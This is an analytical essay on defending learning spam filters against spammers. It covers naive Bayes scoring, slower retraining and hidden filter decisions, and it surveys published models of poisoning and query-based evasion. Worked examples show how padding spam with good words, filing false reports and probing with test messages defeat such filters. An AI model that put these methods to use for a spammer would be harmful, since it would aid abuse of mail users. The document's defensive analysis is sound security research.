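# Slower retraining and hidden filter decisions as defences against adaptive spammers

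## How a learning spam filter works, and how spammers test and corrupt it

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into spam and legitimate mail, meaning mail the recipient wants. A learning filter derives its rules from messages labelled "spam" or "legitimate" by estimating which words and other features separate the two. Operators retrain the filter because spam changes, and much of the new training mail comes from strangers. Spammers can therefore influence what the filter learns if their messages end up among the examples. If they can see which messages get through, they can also keep altering a message until it does.

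Operators can limit corruption by retraining the filter less often, or by letting it change less each time, so that bad examples do less harm before anyone notices them. They can make testing harder by hiding the filter's decisions from senders. However, a filter that learns more slowly goes on delivering a new kind of spam for longer, and hiding decisions means that honest senders aren't told when their mail doesn't arrive.

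### Scoring a message

Most of the early research on attacking spam filters dealt with one method, naive Bayes. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called it the most popular spam filter and listed five programs that used it. Training consists largely of counting. For each word, the program works out how often the word occurs in spam and how often in legitimate mail, and the logarithm of the ratio is the word's weight:

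weight = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

Words more common in spam get positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail, called good words, get negative weights. To score a message, the filter adds up the weights of its words and a constant, log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ], for the overall proportion of spam in the mail. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. The method is called naive because adding the weights is strictly correct only if words occur independently of one another within each class, which they don't.

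Suppose that half of the training mail is spam, so that the constant is zero, and that four words have these frequencies:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 7.4% | 1% | +2.0 |
| discount | 4.5% | 1% | +1.5 |
| agenda | 3.7% | 10% | −1.0 |
| thanks | 4.5% | 10% | −0.8 |

If the threshold is 2 and the scores use natural logarithms, the filter blocks any message it rates as more than about seven times as likely to be spam as legitimate. A message with "pills" and "discount" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "agenda" and "thanks", the score drops to 1.7 and the filter delivers the message, although the sales pitch is unchanged.

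Recipients now report the message as spam, and their copies go into the next training set. Once such copies make up 3% of the spam there, "agenda" occurs in 6.6% of spam instead of 3.7%, and its weight shrinks to −0.4. The weight of "thanks" shrinks to −0.3. Those two changes alone bring the total to 2.8, and the filter blocks the message again. (The same copies also contain "pills" and "discount", whose weights rise, so the real total would be nearer 3.6.)

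Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would have stopped the padded message, which scored 1.7, without any retraining. But it would also block more legitimate mail. Every filter of this type trades false positives (legitimate messages it blocks) against false negatives (spam it delivers).

The example also applies to other methods. Lowd and Meek studied maximum entropy filters too, which set their weights by a different criterion but still compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Large mail services have long used more than a single weighted sum. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that Gmail used a large linear classifier alongside a deep learning classifier, a sender reputation system, and other components. Naive Bayes is still in use. The documentation for Rspamd, an open-source filter, describes a Bayes classifier that since version 3.13 has been able to sort mail into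 more than two classes, such as newsletters and phishing.

### The retraining cycle

A filter adapts to a spammer's changes in a repeated cycle. Mail arrives, a person or program labels it, and the operator trains a new version of the filter, checks it, and puts it into service. The time from one trained version to the next is the retraining interval.

Labels are the weak point, and they come from several sources. Lowd and Meek used messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. *The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described a system that counted clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons together with the results of automatic classification. The security company Kaspersky uses the verdicts of its own anti-spam engine as the labels for one quarantine model, according to Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*.

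Users label few messages, and they report only the filter's mistakes, so the operator has to guess which unreported messages the filter got right. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new campaign (a batch of similar spam from one spammer), careless sampling can put most of it into the training set as legitimate mail. The filter would then learn to treat that spam as legitimate.

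Before releasing a new version of the filter, an operator can compare it with the old one, a step called a release check here. Bursztein listed several ways to do this: running both versions on the same live traffic, trying the new one on a fraction of users, testing it on past mail, or requiring it to classify a curated set of known messages correctly. These checks catch a version that has become visibly worse, but they are less likely to catch one that has become worse for only one sender. Securelist described poisoned models that passed the standard accuracy tests.

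All these steps add to the adaptation delay, the time from a new campaign's first message until the filter blocks the campaign. With weekly retraining, a campaign that starts at a random moment waits three and a half days on average for the next training run, and one that starts just after a run waits the full week. Labelling, checking and release add more time. Weekly retraining is realistic enough that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used it as their example in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* in 2008. But Taylor and colleagues wrote that the source and content of a dedicated campaign can change hourly.

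Some filters have no such waiting period. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016), a paper on protecting support vector machines, a type of classifier, from corrupted training data, describes both designs. Under periodic retraining, new data collect in a buffer, and the operator trains a fresh model after a fixed time or when performance falls below a set level. Under continuous updating, the system classifies each new item and then uses it to adjust the model slightly. The open-source filter SpamAssassin has a feature close to continuous updating. As it scans messages, it automatically trains its Bayes component on those with very high or very low scores. It excludes messages with scores in between, so the most doubtful cases do not become training examples.

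In a more extreme version, called "train-on-everything", the filter retrains itself on every message and takes its own classification as the label. John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile filter project, ran a test filter in this mode, and in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) he named it as one of the things that made a filter easier to corrupt. The padded message from the example scored 1.7, so the filter would file it as legitimate and learn from it as legitimate. Once such copies reach 2% of the legitimate training mail, the weight of "pills" falls from 2.0 to 0.9 and that of "discount" from 1.5 to 0.4. The two words then add up to only 1.3, so the spammer can leave out "agenda" and "thanks".

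### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing a spam message so that the current filter lets it through. Poisoning means sending mail or false spam reports so that the filter learns something wrong the next time it is trained. Adding "agenda" to an advertisement is evasion, but if the filter labels its own training mail, the same message later poisons the filter too, whether or not the spammer intended it.

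Older writing uses the words differently. Graham-Cumming's review calls nearly every attack "poisoning", even adding innocent words to get a single message delivered. It divides attacks by their effect into type I, which get spam through, and type II, which cause false positives. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley (2006) divided attacks by their means, which matters more for choosing a defence. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* separates "causative" attacks, which alter the training, from "exploratory" ones, which look for weaknesses in the finished classifier. For spam filters, these correspond closely to poisoning and evasion.

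Poisoning can serve either purpose. An attacker who wants future spam delivered must get the filter to associate its vocabulary with legitimate mail. One way is to file false reports. Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter. Another way is to send harmless-looking mail in advance. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a toy example in which the planned advertisement reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the message sent ahead of it reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both use the same words, so a filter that considers only single words cannot tell them apart. The attack works only if the filter retrains on the harmless version before the campaign begins, so a long retraining interval makes it harder to arrange, or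 at least slower.

The other purpose is to make the filter block legitimate mail, which requires no false labels. In the four-word filter, a genuine message containing "discount", "agenda" and "thanks" scores −0.3 and is delivered. Suppose an attacker then sends spam full of "agenda" and "thanks", and everyone correctly reports it. When these messages make up 12% of the spam in the training set, "agenda" has a weight of +0.4 and "thanks" of +0.5, while "discount" falls to +1.4. The same correction that helped the filter catch the padded advertisement at 3% now raises the genuine message's score to 2.3, and the filter blocks it.

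Nelson and colleagues suggested two motives for making a filter block wanted mail. A user who keeps losing wanted mail may turn the filter off and so see all the spam, and a company might want to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bids.

Nelson and colleagues also found that attack mail could get into the training set under each common training routine. If the operator trains on all mail, everything the attacker sends goes in. If people label the mail by hand, the attack messages go in correctly labelled as spam. If the operator trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to design messages that the current filter misclassifies, which is more work but may be possible. They assume that nobody inspects the training mail and removes the attack messages by hand.

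### Guessing and asking

Attacks can also be passive or active. In a passive attack the spammer gets no feedback from the filter and must guess, while in an active attack the spammer finds out how the filter classified earlier messages and uses the results. A query is a test message sent to learn whether the filter blocks it. Graham-Cumming distinguished passive from active attacks in a talk at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, and Lowd and Meek took up the distinction the following year.

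Paul Graham, the programmer whose essays made Bayesian filtering popular, argued early on that guessing would fail. He wrote in *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) that a spammer can get past such a filter only by using more good tokens (roughly, words) or fewer bad ones. The good words were supposed to be private. Graham had written the year before, in a passage that Graham-Cumming quotes, that the words that count most in someone's favour are the names of friends and the terms of a trade, which differ from one recipient to the next.

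That holds for a filter trained on one person's mail, but much less for one that a provider trains on everybody's. Providers have a good reason to train a shared filter, as Lowd and Meek did, because each user may label too few messages for a personal one, which was the case with their Hotmail data. A shared filter has the same good words and makes the same decisions for every user, so a spammer who opens an account with the provider can learn from that mailbox what will happen in the others. Barreno and colleagues (2006) described the same trade-off for intrusion detection, where a global set of rules adapts faster to new attacks but anyone with access to a copy can test attacks against it.

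A query returns only a yes or a no, but a spammer can learn a good deal from it when the message scores near the threshold. If the four-word filter blocks a message scoring 2.1 and delivers the same message with "thanks" added, the spammer knows that "thanks" is a good word. A message scoring 10 would be blocked with or without "thanks", so the same test would reveal nothing. In the laboratory, active attacks needed far fewer added words than passive ones, but they took thousands of queries.

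The filter's responses to probes also help an attacker who wants to poison its training data. Laishram and Phoha assumed that the attacker has complete knowledge, but they conceded that a real attacker would probably lack it and would have to begin by probing. So both evasion and poisoning can be active or passive.

### Two defences, and where they conflict

Rate-limited retraining defends against poisoning by deliberately keeping the retraining interval long or limiting how much the filter may change at each retraining. A longer interval gives the operator time to examine the training mail and the new version, and it dilutes a short burst of attack mail with more ordinary mail. A limit on change forces the attacker to sustain the attack over more retrainings. Suppose that no weight in the four-word filter may move by more than 0.05 at a time. The attack that got the genuine message blocked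 would then need 25 retrainings in a row. The limit also slows legitimate corrections. The padded advertisement, which started at 1.7, would reach 1.9 after one retraining and 2.1 after two, so the filter would block it one interval late. The delay is this short because the advertisement started just under the threshold. A spammer who had padded it more heavily would have gained many more intervals.

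Feedback suppression is meant to counter active attacks by keeping senders from learning whether a message was delivered, sent to the spam folder or dropped. Bursztein advised keeping feedback minimal and delaying it as much as possible. Taylor and colleagues counted sorting the spam folder by score among the things to avoid, because it would help users find legitimate messages but would help spammers who test their own mail even more. Barreno and colleagues, in the 2010 paper, thought it impossible to close every feedback channel and claimed only that limiting feedback makes the attacker work harder. The defence does nothing against a passive attack, in which the spammer guesses what will get through without relying on feedback.

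But retraining also defends against evasion, and for that purpose it should be fast. Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only remedy that worked against added good words, provided the operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new ones, which they said they hoped was the case. In a 2006 review, Graham-Cumming called it vital to deny spammers feedback and to retrain regularly. The same year, the Berkeley group raised the opposite concern, that a filter that learns continuously gives an attacker the chance to shape each change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect. They did not recommend a slower schedule, and left "secure re-training" as an open question.

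Graham-Cumming thought that the question was partly answered already, since Lowd and Meek's retraining had worked "even when the retraining data had been poisoned". The data was poisoned only in the review's broad sense of the word, because the added training messages were correctly labelled spam padded with good words. Nobody in that experiment filed false reports or built messages to ruin the filter for legitimate mail. The experiment showed only that fast retraining beats evasion when the labels are correct.

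Slow retraining has a further drawback that neither side of this disagreement spelled out. What a spammer learns by querying the filter stays useful for as long as the filter stays roughly the same, so if the filter changes once a month, every good word found on the first day can be used for a month. An operator who slows the training therefore depends more heavily on hiding the filter's decisions, and spammers can still discover some of them. Judging whether slower retraining is worthwhile would require data on how much poisoned mail a filter learns from at each retraining, how much spam gets through between retrainings, and how many answers spammers obtain despite the hiding.

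## Mathematical models of poisoning when retraining is limited

Slow retraining protects a filter mainly against attacks that need several retrainings in a row. Barreno and colleagues (2006) analysed such an attack on a detector simple enough for exact calculation. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the model to work in 2005 and 2006 on detecting viruses in email and intrusions in networks. The model can be used to quantify the argument for limiting the number of retrainings, although it isn't a model of a spam filter.

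### Dragging a detector towards a target

The detector represents each item as a point whose coordinates are measurements such as word counts, so similar items lie close together. It computes the mean of its training points, accepts everything within a fixed distance R of that mean, and rejects everything else as anomalous. At each retraining, it recomputes the mean from all the points it has accepted so far, while R stays the same. As a safeguard, it never trains on rejected points, much as SpamAssassin trains itself only on mail it has already scored with confidence.

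The attacker wants the detector to accept a target that lies outside the sphere. Sending the target itself doesn't help, because the detector rejects it and is not retrained on it. So the attacker sends points that the detector only just accepts, on the edge of the sphere in the direction of the target. The next retraining shifts the mean, and the sphere with it, in that direction, so the attacker can place the next points a little farther out. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector and controls every training point.

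Let D be the distance the mean has moved, measured in radii. A target four radii from the original mean needs D = 3, since the detector accepts it once it is one radius away. Suppose the attacker has placed M₁ points in total after the first round, M₂ after the second, and so on. In each round the new points sit one radius from the current mean, and the old points average out to the current mean. The mean therefore moves by the new points' share of the total. In round 2, for example, it moves by 1 − M₁/M₂ radii. In round 1 there are no old points, so it moves a full radius. Over T retrainings this adds up to

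D = T − (M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + … + M₍T−1₎/M₍T₎)

Points placed early hold the mean back later, so it doesn't pay to send everything at once. The best plan is to start with one point and multiply the total by the same factor in every round. With M points altogether, this gives the bound

D ≤ T − (T−1) · M^(−1/(T−1)) ≤ T

and, solved for the number of points,

M ≥ ((T−1)/(T−D))^(T−1)

To move the mean by three radii (D = 3), the attacker needs at least four retrainings, because only the first can move it by a full radius. With four, the attacker needs 27 points, placed in batches of 1, 2, 6 and 18. The first batch moves the mean by one radius, and each later batch moves it by two thirds of a radius.

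| Retrainings available | Fewest points for D = 3 | Time with hourly retraining | Time with weekly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | impossible | – | – |
| 4 | 27 | 4 hours | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 16 | 5 hours | 5 weeks |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 hours | 10 weeks |
| no limit | 7.4 (e²) | – | – |

The fractional values are lower limits. In whole points the attacker needs eleven, with ten retrainings or with any larger number.

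The retraining interval matters more when the target is farther away. For D = 10, an attacker needs ten billion points to succeed in eleven retrainings, but only about 198,000 to succeed in twenty. If the filter retrains hourly, the twenty-step attack takes less than a day. If it retrains weekly, the attacker must either wait twenty weeks or send about 50,000 times as many points to finish in eleven.

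The numbers for D = 3 are so small because the detector starts with no data of its own, and a single point can move it by a whole radius. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and gave a stronger bound for a detector that starts with N clean points:

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 clean points, moving the mean by three radii now takes at least 19,100 attack points, however often the detector retrains. If the number of retrainings, T, is also limited, the same derivation gives N · [(T/(T−D))^T − 1], or 255,000 points for four retrainings and about 34,000 for ten. A slow schedule greatly increases the number of attack points needed to reach distant targets but has little effect for nearby ones. For a target just outside the sphere, at D = 0.1, the attacker needs 111 points with a single retraining and 105 with unlimited retraining.

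### Which old points the detector discards

Barreno and colleagues assume that their detector never discards data and that no ordinary traffic arrives during the attack. Kloft and Laskov (2012) changed both assumptions in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector also accepts points within a fixed radius of a mean, but it updates the mean after every accepted point.

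If the detector keeps all old points, then after i attack points its displacement is at most ln(1 + i/n), where n is the number of points it started with. The number of attack points needed therefore again grows exponentially with the displacement, and a displacement of three radii takes at least 19.1n of them. The attack slows down because each new point counts for less as points accumulate, but this is also true of honest new points. Kloft and Laskov objected that keeping everything largely defeats the purpose of a detector that is supposed to adapt.

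So they analysed a fixed window of n points, in which each new point replaces an old one. If the detector subtracts the current average to make room, the displacement after i attack points is exactly i/n radii. A displacement of three radii then takes 3n points, not 19.1n. Discarding a random old point gives the same result on average, and discarding the oldest doesn't help much because the attacker knows in advance which point will go.

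Kloft and Laskov simulated a detector that preserves variety in its window by discarding whichever old point is most similar to the new one. With 100 training points and 500 attack points, the attack still progressed linearly, and it was faster the more dimensions the data had. In high dimensions this rule was worse than subtracting the average. They advised using a large window, which slows the attack in proportion to the window's size but must also slow the response to genuine changes.

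### The attacker's share of the traffic

Kloft and Laskov's most useful result concerns an attacker who supplies only a fraction v of the training points. Each attack point still moves the mean outward by 1/n of a radius. But each ordinary point now pulls it back, and the pull grows with the distance the mean has already moved. The two effects balance at

D = v/(1−v)

and on average the attacker never gets beyond that, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic is stuck at 0.053 radii. Reaching three radii would take 75% of the traffic.

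This cap depends on the detector continuing to accept ordinary points. Once it has moved far enough to reject some of them, the attacker's share of the accepted points rises and the drift speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a rule under which the operator monitors false positives and restores a safe earlier state if their rate exceeds a limit, a. The cap then becomes

D ≤ (v + a(1−v)) / ((1−v)(1−a))

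With 5% of the traffic and a limit of 0.5% on false positives, it rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

This rule works like a release check, and it justifies some delay because the operator has to collect data before measuring the false positive rate reliably. Kloft and Laskov suggested holding new training data back, for 24 hours for example, before the detector learns from it, and added that a busy system could wait less time. This supports waiting long enough to take the measurement, which may be far less than a week.

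Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on ten days of real web traffic from a Fraunhofer research institute. The normal data were 2,950 requests drawn at random from about 145,000, and the targets were 69 attack samples from 20 known exploits. When the attacker controlled all new traffic and the detector discarded the old point most similar to each new one, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of a 250-point training set. The attack progressed about half as fast as the i/n formula predicts, which they attribute to the approximations needed to turn ideal attack points into real requests.

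Kloft and Laskov then calculated that the exploits would each require between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Simulations at both ends of the range agreed closely. For the hardest exploit, the attack worked with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the easiest, it worked with 6% and failed with 4.5%. They thought that generating so much traffic would be prohibitively expensive on a busy website. Email may be different, since spammers already send in bulk.

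All 20 exploits in this test lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere. The rule that three retrainings can't produce D = 3, a distance of three radii, would therefore not have protected the detector from any of them.

### Why a longer interval doesn't weaken a steady attack

The two analyses fit together if the detector retrains from scratch each time on the traffic that has arrived since the last retraining. An attacker with a share v moves the mean by v radii at the first retraining. At the second, the attack points can sit one radius beyond the new mean, so the total becomes v + v². After T retrainings it is

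D = v + v² + … + v^T

The sum equals T when v = 1, which is the absolute limit given by Barreno and colleagues. It equals v/(1−v), the cap given by Kloft and Laskov, when v is below 1 and the number of retrainings is unlimited. A longer interval between retrainings can deprive the attacker of at most the terms after the first, which come from successive rounds.

| Attacker's share | D after 1 retraining | D after 4 | D with no limit |
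|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 15% | 0.150 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2.05 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 4.00 | unlimited |

The number of retrainings is decisive when an attacker controls most of the training data, but it hardly matters when the attacker controls 1%. For the web traffic, the formula implies that allowing only one retraining would raise the share an attacker must control from 15.2% to 17.9% for the hardest exploit and from 5.5% to 5.8% for the easiest.

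The retraining interval doesn't change the poisoned share of the training set either. Suppose 10,000 messages an hour go into the training set and a spammer supplies 100 of them. A filter that retrains hourly learns from 100 poisoned messages in 10,000, while one that retrains weekly learns from 16,800 in 1.68 million. Both sets are 1% poisoned, and because a naive Bayes filter computes its weights from proportions, the poison shifts the weights equally in both cases.

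If one retraining is enough for the attack to succeed, weekly retraining delays the damage by up to a week but does not reduce it. It can also make the damage last longer, because the poisoned filter stays in use until the next retraining. This case is realistic. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports laboratory attacks that made the open-source filter SpamBayes unusable with as little as 1% of the training messages.

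The main question for such attacks is how much damage a given amount of poison can do in one training run. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied this for operators who remove outliers and then train once. They calculated approximate upper limits on the damage from a broad family of attacks, and constructed an attack that came close to the limit. Their calculation does not include the retraining interval.

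Weekly retraining does dilute a short burst of poisoned messages. If the spammer sends 1,000 of them in one hour and then stops, they make up 10% of that hour's training mail but only 0.06% of the week's. Retraining every hour on the last seven days of mail also dilutes them, because the dilution comes from the size of the training window. An operator can therefore get it without retraining less often.

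The retraining interval matters much more when the operator also limits how much the filter may change at each retraining. Under such a limit, the attack on the four-word filter needed 25 retrainings, which take about a day if the filter retrains hourly and almost six months if it retrains weekly.

### Fast and slow poisoning

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied a classifier that adjusts its weights slightly after every labelled example instead of retraining at intervals. The attacker can insert examples anywhere in the stream and wants the classifier to end up with a particular set of weights. Wang and colleagues asked which defences make this slow or impossible.

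Simply refusing examples with very large measurements doesn't impose the exponential burden on attackers found in the sphere model. A simple attack gets close to its target quickly against this defence, and getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of extra examples. When the size limit is strict, the number of examples needed is roughly inversely proportional to both that limit and the size of the learning step. Halving the step therefore roughly doubles the number the attacker needs, but it also halves the effect of each honest example. Wang and colleagues similarly noted that an operator who tightens the size limit too far rejects clean examples and slows down learning.

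Having someone other than the attacker label the examples can be a much stronger defence, but poisoning is again fast if correctly labelled examples exist that push the classifier even slightly in the direction the attacker wants. If all the available examples lie in a convex region that contains nothing in that direction, no number of them is enough for the attack to succeed. Between these cases, the attack can be anything from rapid to impossible. Attackers of spam filters can often find useful examples with correct labels, such as the spam full of "agenda" and "thanks" in the four-word filter.

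Wang and colleagues also considered defences that compare each example with the class averages of a clean starting set. One of these limits how far an example may lie from its class average along the line joining the two averages, and they found it highly effective overall. Against an attacker restricted to fixed positions in the stream, defences worked well when there were few features and the classes were far apart, but poisoning was easier with many features and classes close together. These last conditions roughly describe spam that imitates legitimate mail.

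An attacker may also poison the training data gradually. Nelson's thesis includes a "Boiling Frog" attack on a detector of unusual network traffic that retrained every week. The attacker added misleading traffic and increased its volume by a constant percentage each week. Increases of 5% or 15% made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks to reach the same result but were harder to notice. The volume doubles after five retrainings at 15% and after seventy at 1%. Seventy retrainings would take less than three days if they were hourly. Weekly retraining gives the operator more than a year to notice the attack, though the changes from one version to the next are just as small.

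Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, give the best argument for making time part of the defence. They point out that an attacker can often create any number of poisoned examples but can't backdate them. They therefore measure an attack by its earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) and its duration. The assumption about dates suits email well because the receiving provider can record when each message arrives.

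Their defence trains a separate classifier on each month's data and has the latest 24 vote. An attack that began six months ago can have corrupted only the last six. If enough of the older 18 agree, the attacker cannot change the result, regardless of how much poison they supplied. Even if all the clean classifiers agree, they are guaranteed to win the vote only when no more than eleven of the 24 are corrupted.

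Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, each to be assigned to one of 41 categories. For a sizable share of the headlines, the vote provably withstood attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, and attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Overall accuracy fell only slightly.

The protection has two weaknesses for spam. Spammers don't start from nothing on a known date, and a group that has been poisoning the training mail for two years can have affected all 24 classifiers. The vote also can't distinguish poison from news. If 24 monthly classifiers all deliver a certain kind of spam, 13 later ones must learn to block it before the majority changes. Some of the headlines show how quickly old data can become misleading. A single classifier trained on the latest month sorted 59% of world news headlines correctly, but one trained on the latest twelve months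 managed only 26%. (For travel, the longer period was better.)

### What the models leave out

The sphere models have no labels. Whatever the detector accepts, it learns as normal, which is why no retraining can move it by more than one radius. In a spam filter, a false "not spam" report can add a message the filter would have rejected to the legitimate training mail. The attacker therefore doesn't have to stay near the edge of what the filter already accepts, and the limit D ≤ T has no direct equivalent. The models also leave out the opposite effect of correct reports, which catch spam that the filter has wrongly accepted.

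A single distance is also a poor description of a filter with thousands of separate word weights. For example, a specialist term that occurs in 0.1% of legitimate mail and 0.01% of spam has a weight of −2.3 in a word-counting filter. If an attacker puts the term into 1% of the training spam, its weight becomes +2.3, which is strong evidence of spam. The change can be this large because so few ordinary messages contain the term and could correct the error. In the sphere model, the same 1% share moves the mean by only a hundredth of a radius.

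None of these models includes a person inspecting the training data. The closest feature is Kloft and Laskov's automatic return to a safe state when false positives rise. Inspection may well be the best reason for a long interval between retrainings, but how much a reviewer gains from having a week instead of an hour depends on what the reviewer looks for, which the models don't include.

In these models, the sphere detector also loses nothing by learning late. Kloft and Laskov's analysis of limited shares keeps the average of ordinary traffic constant, and Barreno and colleagues' analysis includes no new ordinary traffic. Neither includes new spam campaigns, so their calculations of the value of slower retraining don't count the spam that gets through in the meantime.

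## Mathematical models of hidden decisions and of who adapts faster

A sender who learns whether one message got through gains at most one bit of information about the filter. Ten such results can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, and twenty can distinguish about a million. The value of hiding decisions therefore depends on how many results a spammer needs and how much the filter changes while the spammer collects them.

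### What a spammer needs to find out

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the problem its usual form, which they called adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The spammer has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, but the filter blocks it. Changes to that message have a higher cost the more they hurt the pitch. In the simplest version, each added or removed word has a cost of one. The spammer also has one message that the filter delivers, and can test any other message against the filter. The aim is to find a delivered message whose cost is close to the lowest possible, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

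Lowd and Meek considered a type of filter easy to attack if the number of queries an attacker needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. They proved that linear filters, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, are easy to attack in this sense.

The strongest guarantee is for features that can take any value, where the spammer can get within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost. The method in the proof turns a blocked message into a delivered one, one feature at a time, until the decision flips, which takes at most n queries for n features. It then finds a message almost exactly at the threshold and measures each feature's weight from there by repeatedly halving the range in which the decision flips. The total number of queries is roughly n times the number of halvings. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight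 per unit of cost.

Words that are either present or absent make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. But the spammer can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, if every change counts equally. The method starts from a delivered message, drops any unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one wherever the filter still delivers the result. It stops when neither step is possible. No disguise can then have fewer than half as many changes, because one of its changes would do more to get the message past the filter than some two of the current ones combined, and the method could still replace those two.

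In the four-word filter, the advertisement with "agenda" and "thanks" added scores 1.7. Dropping either word would raise the score to 2.7 or 2.5, above the threshold of 2. But if "minutes" has a weight of −1.6, the spammer can replace both words with it and get a score of 1.9.

These replacements take many queries. With 20 changes and 1,000 candidate words, there are 190 pairs to replace and about 190,000 combinations to test in one round. Lowd and Meek found that testing ten pairs was enough, which reduces the round to about 10,000 queries.

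### How few queries could be enough

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the analysis to filters for which either the blocked or the delivered messages form a convex region, meaning that anything on a straight line between two members also belongs to it. This covers linear filters and the sphere detector. For filters with a convex blocked region, they proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer than

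max(D, L)

queries, where D is the number of features and L is the number of halvings needed for the desired precision. They also found a method that needs on the order of L + √L · D queries when the cost is the sum of the separate changes, so the lower bound is nearly the best possible.

For example, suppose a spammer faces a filter with 1,000 features, knows the lowest cost to within a factor of 1,024, and wants to get within 10% of it. This takes seven halvings. No method can guarantee this with fewer than 1,000 queries, and Nelson and colleagues' simplest method needs at most 14,000. Doubling the number of features only doubles both figures.

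The result is very different if the spammer's changes are measured by straight-line distance from the ideal message. With 100 features, getting within 10% of the shortest distance that evades the filter can take more than 10³⁷ queries, and getting within a factor of two can take 1.3 million. But Nelson and colleagues considered the sum of the changes the natural measure for spam, so filter designers can't count on this protection.

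*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed by an attacker who knows the learning method and the kind of data but not the training examples. Each yes-or-no answer is one bit, so after q answers the attacker can have arrived at no more than 2^q different plans. If no single plan works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs about 20 queries to succeed reliably.

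Głuch and Urbanke applied this argument to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each item the label of the most similar training example. On an artificial task, the number of queries needed grew at least in proportion to the number of training examples. They thought linear classifiers might be far less secure. This is plausible for a large shared spam filter, since the weight of a common word hardly depends on which of several million messages the operator used. A spammer with a similar collection of mail could guess many of the weights without sending any queries.

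All these bounds have limits when applied to email. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the features, can query any combination of them, and faces a filter that doesn't change. A real spammer has to write a message that produces the desired combination, which can be difficult. But a spammer rarely needs the best possible disguise. Any message that passes the filter and still sells the product is enough, and finding one may take far fewer queries than the lower bounds suggest.

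### Withholding, delaying and blurring the answers

If the spammer needs 14,000 answers and learns the result of only one query in ten, the attack takes 140,000 queries. Withholding most answers therefore increases the number of queries proportionally, but an active attack becomes passive only if the filter withholds every answer.

The spammer also does not have to choose the queries carefully. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if an operator can efficiently learn a type of filter from labelled mail, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy from the filter's decisions on the same kind of mail. Leaked decisions about ordinary messages are therefore useful to the spammer too. But the copy only has to agree with the filter on most mail, so it may be wrong about the unusual messages a spammer wants to send.

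Delaying the answers is a limited defence, because many queries don't depend on one another and can run in parallel, as Lowd and Meek suggested on a poster for their paper. If every answer takes a day, 14,000 queries sent one after another take 38 years. The simplest search by Nelson and colleagues would take only a week, because it has seven rounds and the spammer can send all 2,000 queries of a round at once. A filter that retrains daily will have changed several times by then, but one that retrains monthly still leaves the spammer about three weeks to use the result. Delay therefore works best with fast retraining, which is a problem for an operator who wants to combine feedback suppression with rate-limited retraining.

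An operator can also make the answers unreliable. Suppose that the filter reverses each decision with a probability of 20%, independently every time. The spammer can send several copies of the same query and go by the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong if two or three of the answers are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

| Copies of the query | Chance that the majority is wrong |
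|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% |
| 21 | 0.1% |

If the spammer sends 45 copies of each query and takes the majority answer, the chance that any of the 14,000 majorities is wrong is below 5%. The noise therefore raises the number of queries from 14,000 to 630,000, which is a real obstacle, but it also makes the filter too inaccurate to use. If the filter was wrong about 1% of mail before, it is now wrong about 20.6%, so it blocks about a fifth of legitimate mail and delivers about a fifth of undisguised spam.

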